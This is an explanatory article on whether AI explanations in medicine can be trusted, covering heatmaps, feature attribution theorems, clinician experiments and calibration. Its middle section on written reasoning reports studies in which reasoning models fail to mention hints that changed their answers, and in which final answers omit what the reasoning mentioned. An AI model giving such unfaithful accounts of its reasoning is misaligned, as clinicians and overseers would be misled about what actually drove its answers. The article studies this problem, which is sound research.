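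For each reported finding, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the corners and background. Fewer than 3% of the maps were less concentrated there than a uniform map would be, so the maps almost never looked suspicious. To test whether concentration separated correct findings from incorrect ones, they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct finding scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance would give 50%. The figure for concentration was 48% at the first hospital and 62% in Hanoi. The distance between the network's output and its decision threshold, which can be calculated without a heatmap, separated them better, at 65% and 69%.

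Combining the heatmap measure with the network's confidence never improved error detection by more than about one percentage point. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of the findings farthest from the threshold reduced the share of wrong ones from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50%, and at the first hospital this slightly increased the share of wrong findings.

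A false alarm usually comes from what looks like strong evidence of the disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, as real disease does. A map that concentrates on the chest may still mark the wrong part of it, so the team also compared maps with radiologists' outlines on X-rays from Stanford. The brightest point fell inside the outlined area in 57.5% of cases, while other radiologists hit the area in 88.8%. Some of the findings counted as wrong at the first hospital were probably right, because its labels came from written reports and contain errors.

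Heatmaps do worse on some newer decision aids. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. They compared maps of the models' attention with occlusion maps, which show how much the answer changes when each part of the image is covered. For MedGemma-4B, the correlation was −0.10 on one set of X-rays and +0.06 on another, both too close to zero for the attention map to show which regions mattered to the answer. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received the question without the X-ray, so a heatmap beside its answer would suggest that the model relied on the image much more than it did.

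Two conventional X-ray classifiers did produce Grad-CAM maps that matched the radiologists' regions better than shuffled maps did. A hospital therefore needs evidence for the specific model and explanation method it plans to use.

### The same share, opposite behavior

The attractive mathematical properties of SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not guarantee that the shares they assign to features predict how the model will behave. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods with two of these properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value. It is linear if, in a model that adds separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function.

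Two models that use nothing but temperature show the problem. The reference is 37 °C and the patient has 39 °C.

| Temperature | 37 °C | 38.5 °C | 39 °C | 39.2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Any complete method gives temperature a share of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 in both models. But if the patient gets slightly warmer, A's output rises and B's falls. More generally, the proof shows that someone can construct a model with any combination of share and behavior near the patient by changing the function between the patient and the reference.

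Suppose a user sees only the share and has to decide whether the model has a certain behavior, such as rising with temperature. Sensitivity is the chance of recognizing the behavior when it is there, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out. The theorem says that, in the worst case over all the allowed models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing. It applies to any class of models flexible enough to include these bent functions, as neural networks are. It does not apply to purely linear models, whose behavior the shares do reveal.

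A worst-case theorem may not reflect how models trained on real data behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance. Shapley values remain a valid way to divide a total, but it is a mistake to infer from a positive share that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a zero that the model doesn't use the feature.

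*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that shares add up. For example, the patch and the scanner marker always appeared together in the training X-rays, so equally accurate models can rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore changes when the supplier retrains. A ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe some of the models or leave the two features tied.

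### When methods disagree about one case

Practitioners regularly encounter these differences. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. On news sentences, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked segments almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

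When shown conflicting explanations, practitioners mostly chose a favorite method or did not know what to do. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question, because each method makes its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent. These assumptions account for much of the disagreement, but some comes from random variation between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's.

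*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between explanation methods as evidence that an explanation is not a quirk of one technique, and disagreement as a sign of where an analyst should investigate. This is sensible as long as the methods are really different. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so the theorem applies to both, and their agreement cannot rule out the failure it describes.

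### Does written reasoning report what drove the answer?

Written reasons are easier to read than heatmaps, and researchers can test whether they are faithful by adding a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge the hint.

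Text hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Acknowledgment was most common when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79.4%), less common for the professor's opinion (53.9%) and least common for the supposed earlier answer (35.5%).

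The result about the professor's opinion is the most worrying one for decision support. Suppose a physician writes "probably pneumonia" in a patient's notes, and a language model given those notes produces the same diagnosis, citing the fever and the shadow. The physician would take this as an independent second opinion, but the model may only be repeating the note.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. A second automatic method put the overall acknowledgment rate at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, but a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues measured only 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the difference in DeepSeek-R1's rates to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current ones. Still, every model tested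 did not mention some of the hints that changed its answers.

The final answer a user sees may reveal less than the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, though brevity may also explain the omissions. In either case, a physician who sees only the final answer does not learn about the hint.

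Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes asking for an answer without reasoning, inserting an error, and replacing the text with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task, but a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. These findings suggest that the written steps of a long dose calculation deserve more confidence than three sentences justifying an obvious diagnosis.

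A hospital can also test the stated reasons directly. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If that factor is a fever, for example, an engineer can delete the fever from the record and run the case again. The paper also suggests training models for this consistency, which could make their stated reasons more faithful.

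### Exposing a gross fault

Defenders of these methods reply that an imperfect explanation can still expose a gross fault. For example, chest X-ray classifiers learn shortcuts specific to a hospital or scanner, which is partly why they often do worse elsewhere. If many heatmaps highlight the marker in the corner of the X-ray, an engineer can suspect a shortcut without knowing exactly how much each region contributed to the prediction.

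This works when the fault is in a place that people know to be irrelevant, such as a marker in the corner. A slight blur from the portable scanner covers the lungs too, so a model that relied on the blur could produce a map that looks normal. The method must also respond to the model's trained weights. A method that behaves like an edge detector will outline the marker's sharp letters on every X-ray, whether or not the model uses them.

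An explanation that suggests a problem is more informative than one that does not. If a model writes that it followed a hint, that is useful evidence, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that it did not. For example, Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Similarly, a model may still have relied on a marker that its heatmap does not highlight.

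The engineer should therefore treat the heatmap as a hypothesis and test it by changing the images. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to give an over 90% chance of detecting whether a small change to a ten-pixel watermark moves the output by more than 1%, provided that the output cannot jump abruptly. That many runs would be feasible in a laboratory but not at the bedside.

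The simpler test of removing the marker from a few hundred scans needs a control, in which the engineer covers a patch of the same size elsewhere. If covering the scanner's marker lowers the X-ray aid's average output by 0.30 and covering the control patch lowers it by 0.02, the aid relies on the marker, and the hospital can send it back for retraining. Sadanandan and Behzadan used this kind of control on CheXagent, a vision-language model built for chest X-rays. On one dataset, hiding the area radiologists had annotated weakened its answers much more than hiding a random area did, and on another there was no clear difference.

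## Do people decide better when they see an explanation?

A physician with a patient waiting can check a heatmap only against the X-ray and the examination, whereas an engineer can alter a few hundred images and run the model again. Regulators have nevertheless called for AI models to include explanations, partly so that clinicians can catch the models' mistakes.

Researchers tested this on 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They also judged three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model.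 About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. This last difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better. With the biased model, the heatmaps may therefore have done slight harm or undone more than half of the damage, but they did not undo all of it.

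### Earlier experiments

Experiments with members of the public had already cast doubt on whether explanations improve decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some people saw the model's formula, while others saw only its estimate. Those who saw a short formula predicted the model's output better, but were no better at following the model when that would have helped them. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

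In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative and to answer questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was about as accurate as the people. Working with it improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

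Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and showing explanations made no significant difference to this. But comparisons between experiments are weak evidence about explanations, because the experiments also differed in tasks, participants and models. Varying the explanation within one experiment gives stronger evidence.

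### Visual puzzles and law questions

Cohen and colleagues gave 27 master's students puzzles in which a picture is missing from a grid of patterns and the student must choose it from eight options. Each student first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their choice, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a few lines of reasoning from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or an occlusion heatmap for DCNet, a network built for such puzzles.

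| | Students' accuracy | Their confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students were more accurate after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing the explanation as well made them more confident but no more accurate, and it did not help them catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, they chose the right picture 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a drop that could easily be due to chance in so small a group.

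A larger experiment with the same kind of puzzle split 100 students into five groups of 20. The researchers picked ten hard puzzles for each student so that the AI was right on six. Students without AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. There were no significant differences between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw written reasons, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option.

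The groups did seem to differ in how often they corrected the AI's mistakes. Students who saw written reasons corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers (13 of 80), while students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% (30 of 80). But the test across all four groups gave p = .055, so if the format made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about one time in 18. The 80 answers in each group also came from only 20 people. This is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more students, but not enough to conclude that written reasons make errors harder to notice.

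Cohen and colleagues also tested "selective automation" on the data they had collected. This rule uses the AI's answer when its highest probability is far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. All of the gain came from cases where the AI was right. The share of the AI's right answers that were kept rose from 75.8% to 95.0%, while error recovery fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. The students had been rejecting right answers even when the AI's probabilities clearly favored them. The researchers calculated the score afterward from the responses of 20 students, so nobody yet knows how well the rule would work with new people and puzzles.

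The results were very different on the LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the probabilities and one set of written reasons, and human experts wrote a second set.

| Shown to the student | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
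| Answer and AI's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who read the AI's own reasons beat the 60% that the AI scored alone. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, although they still missed over half of the errors. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, so one is probably a misprint, but separate comparisons between the groups confirm the advantage in accuracy. The probabilities were of little use because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

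Cohen and colleagues suggest that reasons in words suit a question in words, whereas a student with a visual puzzle has to translate them back into shapes. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models, and the reasons may have differed in quality. It also doesn't explain why students who read the experts' reasons, which were in words too, scored only 7 points higher than those who saw the answer alone.

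### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a more general account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people skip it and accept the answer. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI that suggested the way out. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to follow. Larger rewards for right answers also reduced it.

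A simple inequality shows what an explanation would have to change. Let *c* be the cost of checking, *q* the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *L* the loss from accepting it. Checking is worthwhile when

c < q × d × L.

Suppose the X-ray aid is wrong in one case in five, a physician's check catches half of its errors, and accepting an error is as bad as 60 minutes of extra work. (The harm to a patient can be far greater, but using minutes keeps the units the same.) The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes, so a one-minute look at the marked part of the lung is worth the time, but a ten-minute review of the whole record is not.

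An explanation can make a model's answer easier to check by showing the physician where to look. It can also make an error easier to catch by stating something specific that the physician can find to be false. But people act on their own estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong, and a fluent explanation may lower that estimate without making the model more accurate. The physician could then be less inclined to check the answer, even though the explanation has made checking easier.

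People seem to save their effort for cases where it might matter. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, paid online participants to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. They spent about 46% less time on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. This was the easiest case in the set, and the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read further.

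The law questions fit this account well, because a reader can compare each step of the written argument with the text of the question. The puzzles fit it too, because a heatmap marks the shapes that affected the network's output but does not show the rule connecting them, so the student still has to find it. A heatmap over the lower left lung also does not show whether the white patch there is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure, so the clinicians who received biased predictions still had to make that judgment themselves.

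The experts' reasons fit this account less well, since a reader should be able to check those too. Students rated the experts' reasons as less clear than the AI's, 3.70 against 4.40 on a five-point scale, so those reasons may have taken more effort to follow. That would make the result consistent with the account, but nobody measured the effort of checking separately. A proper test would time people as they check each kind of explanation and then use those times to predict which kind helps.

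### When clinicians can confirm what they see

A doctor should be able to check a mark on a brain scan easily. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 participants to look for bleeding in head CT scans. Fifty were radiologists, and the others were trainees or doctors from other fields. Each participant read the same 50 cases in three sessions, once without AI, once with only the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

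*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who would get 80 of 100 such cases right alone would get about 88 right with this help. That comparison does not separate the effect of the annotations from the effect of the prediction. However, Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. The account predicts a benefit here because a reader who has overlooked a small bleed can often confirm it once someone points to it.

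Readings with correct annotated advice were only 1.8 seconds shorter than readings without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps careful readers still look at the whole scan after checking the marked area, as a hospital would want.

In this trial, rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice, partly because users had more chances to do it. When an aid is right in 80% of cases, its users have four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, also found underreliance to be the more common and more harmful problem. An explanation that only makes people follow the aid more often can therefore raise average accuracy without helping anyone notice the aid's errors.

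Experiments that use only correct advice cannot show whether an explanation helps people judge the advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes one such experiment, in which annotations mostly helped doctors who were not X-ray specialists. These doctors may have checked the marked area and agreed with the advice, or they may have found the advice more convincing just because it came with marks. An experiment would need to include wrong advice to distinguish these two possibilities.

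In a chest X-ray study that RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reported in 2024, some physicians saw the AI's advice with the important part of the image marked, and others saw it with similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with marked images and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Marking the image helped physicians accept right advice, but wrong advice usually misled both groups.

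Dermatologists have had better results with explanations that combine words and marked regions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that such explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust compared with AI that gave no explanation. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports a gain in accuracy. These explanations should be easy to check, because a dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the marked border and disagree.

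Some evidence from chest X-rays suggests that heatmaps affect how much people rely on AI advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners relied too much on AI advice when it came with a text explanation. Adding heatmaps to the text reduced this overreliance.

### Written reasons for right and wrong diagnoses

More recent trials have compared different kinds of written explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's best guess with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were most accurate,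 scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 above the group with the best guess.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. Their figures give little support for this when the reasoning is compared with the best guess alone. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, while those who saw only the best guess followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the short text around it was accurate. The reasoning did far better than a list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases.

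GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 in the best-guess format. That one extra correct diagnosis could directly account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point gain. An analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favored the step-by-step format, but the researchers found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Whether the gain comes from the model or the reader matters for the claim that doctors use the reasoning to catch mistakes, though it may not matter to a hospital choosing between the two displays.

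The radiologists followed more errors from the list of five than from the best guess, even though the list gave them more information. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete list, so readers stop considering anything else. In the inequality, the list may lower a reader's estimate of *q*, and checking five options also takes longer than checking one.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with and without medical training. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with help from an AI that classified 10 of them correctly. The participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with a heatmap, similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. AI advice raised their accuracy from 69.7% to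 75.8% overall. The table shows the change for each format in percentage points.

| Shown with the AI's prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow advice. When the AI was wrong, written reasons hurt significantly more than the prediction alone (p = .035), though overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. The usual error in the written reasons was to apply a real criterion, such as asymmetry, to a harmless mole that only partly met it. They seldom described features that were not there. A lay reader can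 easily look for asymmetry but learns little from doing so without knowing how much is normal.

Average accuracy is a poor way to choose between these formats. If the changes in the table held for an AI of any accuracy, people would be more accurate on average with written reasons than with the prediction alone whenever the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases. Choosing by average accuracy would then favor the most persuasive format for almost any useful aid, even if some of the errors it led people to accept were missed melanomas.

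Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, in which they had to name the skin disease themselves. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing written reasons raised it by 17.7. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation. They did in this sample, but the difference of 8.1 points could easily be due to chance (p = .268).

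Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. Xu told Zewe that clinicians compare the AI's answer with a diagnosis they have already formed, whereas lay people may base their whole opinion on the explanation. That fits the account, since medical knowledge makes checking easier and more revealing. But the doctors were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy also can't distinguish a doctor who ignored the advice from one who changed one wrong diagnosis for another. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and were more likely than the doctors to get cases right only when the AI was right.

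A test can also be too easy to reveal differences in accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung diseases with explanations in the form of decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, but the doctors chose from three options and were right about 97% of the time. The study also had no condition without an explanation. Decision trees took the least mental effort, flowcharts took the longest to use, and highlighted text earned the most trust, but none of these measures showed whether a doctor would notice an error.

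### Crowd workers and short case descriptions

Many experiments on explanations use online workers because they are cheap to recruit in large numbers. In the dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases, and their final answers in those cases were no less accurate than in the others. Their final accuracy was 72.3%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI, which was 73% accurate. If explanations make no difference in such an experiment, the reason may be that participants gained little by reading them, so the result may not show whether a doctor who read them would benefit.

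Online experiments are still useful for testing a mechanism. A researcher can double the reward or shorten the explanation and see whether overreliance changes, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with their mazes. The effect may well run in the same direction for doctors, but its size will probably differ, because doctors know more about the cases, have more at stake and often have less time than online participants.

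Experiments that give written cases to real clinicians test people with the relevant expertise but leave out most of the conditions of clinical work. The doctors who saw skin photographs could not examine the patient or ask how long the rash had been there. On a ward, the physician with the X-ray aid can listen to the lungs or repeat the scan, which gives more ways to catch an error than any explanation does. The physician may also be interrupted or near the end of a long shift. It is hard to say whether these extra checks or the interruptions and long hours have more effect on error recovery.

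Clinicians can also differ widely in ways that average results don't show. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied how clinicians estimate the age of a pregnancy from images. Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence, but the small further gain in performance was not significant. Some did worse with explanations than without them. A hospital with six radiologists would need to know how its own staff respond to explanations.

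The error rates in these experiments are usually much higher than a hospital would accept. The AI was wrong on 40% of the students' puzzles and law questions, and half of the AI predictions in the 13-state experiment came from a biased model. Researchers need many errors to measure error recovery. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, a hospital would have to collect 1,600 readings to observe 80 responses to wrong advice, as many as each small group of students provided. The hospital can instead add known errors to a shorter test, but its physicians may then become suspicious and check the advice more often than they would on the ward.

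## What does a model's confidence figure mean?

Like ChatGPT-5 on the law questions, an X-ray aid can give a high probability to a wrong answer. The network calculates a probability of 0.80 for pneumonia without using any record of how often it was right, but a physician will read the number as meaning that 80 of every 100 such patients have pneumonia.

### From scores to probabilities

Suppose a version of the aid chooses between pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Its last layer produces a raw score for each diagnosis, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the K scores z₁ … z_K into probabilities:

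pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's confidence is the probability of the answer it gives, here 0.67 for pneumonia. In a yes-or-no aid, an output of 0.10 for pneumonia is a confidence of 0.90 in "no pneumonia". (A language model applies softmax to its next token, so it has no such figure for a whole sentence.)

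The softmax function turns any set of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If scores of 2, 1 and 0 are doubled to 4, 2 and 0, the model's answer stays the same but its confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Only a comparison with real results can show which figure is closer to how often the model is right.

Training tends to make the scores too large. It minimizes a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, so a network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still reduce the penalty by enlarging its scores. It will then be overconfident on new images, where it makes more mistakes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a 110-layer image network. Late in training, the network's probabilities on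 test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Developers who select a network by accuracy alone may therefore pick one with poor probabilities.

### Ambiguous X-rays and unfamiliar ones

A model's prediction can be uncertain because the case itself is unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty) or because data or knowledge is limited (epistemic uncertainty). According to Tomsett and colleagues, an image classifier should show high aleatoric uncertainty when an image resembles its training images but lacks the features needed to choose between answers. It should show high epistemic uncertainty when the image looks different from anything it was trained on.

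A white patch in the lower left lung may be pneumonia or fluid from heart failure, and one frontal X-ray may not contain enough information to tell which. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so training on thousands more such X-rays would not remove it, although a blood test might identify the cause in this patient. If the developers trained the aid only on adults' X-rays, its uncertainty about a six-year-old's X-ray is epistemic, and they could reduce it by adding children's X-rays to the training data.

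The softmax figure does not distinguish these cases. It may be 0.55 for either patient, or 0.99 for the child, because the formula does not measure how closely an image resembles the training images. Yet the physician should order another test for the adult and disregard the aid for the child. Tomsett and colleagues add that an explanation alone could mislead the user about an unfamiliar image, because the features the network extracts from it may be meaningless.

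### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts n answers into M bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

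where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose the X-ray aid gives 100 answers at 0.90 confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 0.60, of which 60 are right. The ECE is ½ × |0.75 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.075.

Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. The confidence figures for these 200 answers score 59% (counting ties as half) on the measure Chapagai and colleagues used for heatmaps, where 50% is chance.

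The aid is right in 135 of the 200 cases, or 67.5%. If it displayed 0.675 for every patient, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the physician could not tell which answers to check.

| Confidence shown | ECE | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or 0.60 | 0.075 | 59% | 0.225 |
| 0.75 or 0.60 | 0 | 59% | 0.214 |
| 0.675 every time | 0 | 50% | 0.219 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Both better calibration and better discrimination lower the score, so the second row scores better than the third, although their ECE is the same.

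Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, report both measures because the ECE depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable in small tests. If an aid is truly right 80% of the time at 0.80 confidence, the number of correct answers in a test of 100 such cases will still differ from 80 by about 3 on average, by chance.

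A low ECE can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the aid assigns a confidence of 0.80 to 50 portable scans and 50 fixed scans, and gets 30 of the portable scans and all of the fixed scans right. It is right on 80 of the 100 scans, so the ECE is zero, but its confidence for the portable scans should have been 0.60.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy for poor calibration is to divide every raw score by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. After training, the developers freeze the weights and find the T that minimizes the −ln(p) penalty on labeled cases they did not use for training. They then use that T for all later patients. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

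With T = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Pneumonia still ranks first. Temperature scaling never changes which answer ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same. However, if a hospital sets its alarm at 0.60, a case whose probability falls from 0.65 to 0.58 would no longer trigger it.

In the example with 200 answers, a temperature of 2 turns each 0.90 into 0.75, which is correct, but also turns each 0.60 into 0.55, which is now too low. The ECE falls from 0.075 to about 0.025. The best-fitting temperature is slightly lower, about 1.9. The cases keep the same ranking, so discrimination stays at 59%. A single temperature also cannot correct portable and fixed scans in opposite directions.

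Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling in 2017, when deep networks were badly overconfident. An old 5-layer network had an ECE of 4.9% on a set of small photographs in 100 categories, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%, and it generally did better than more complicated methods on the image tasks.

Later results are more mixed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer image networks were both more accurate and better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found underconfidence in still newer ones. On the photograph collection ImageNet, the network ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older network, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8% of the time and had an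 ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively.

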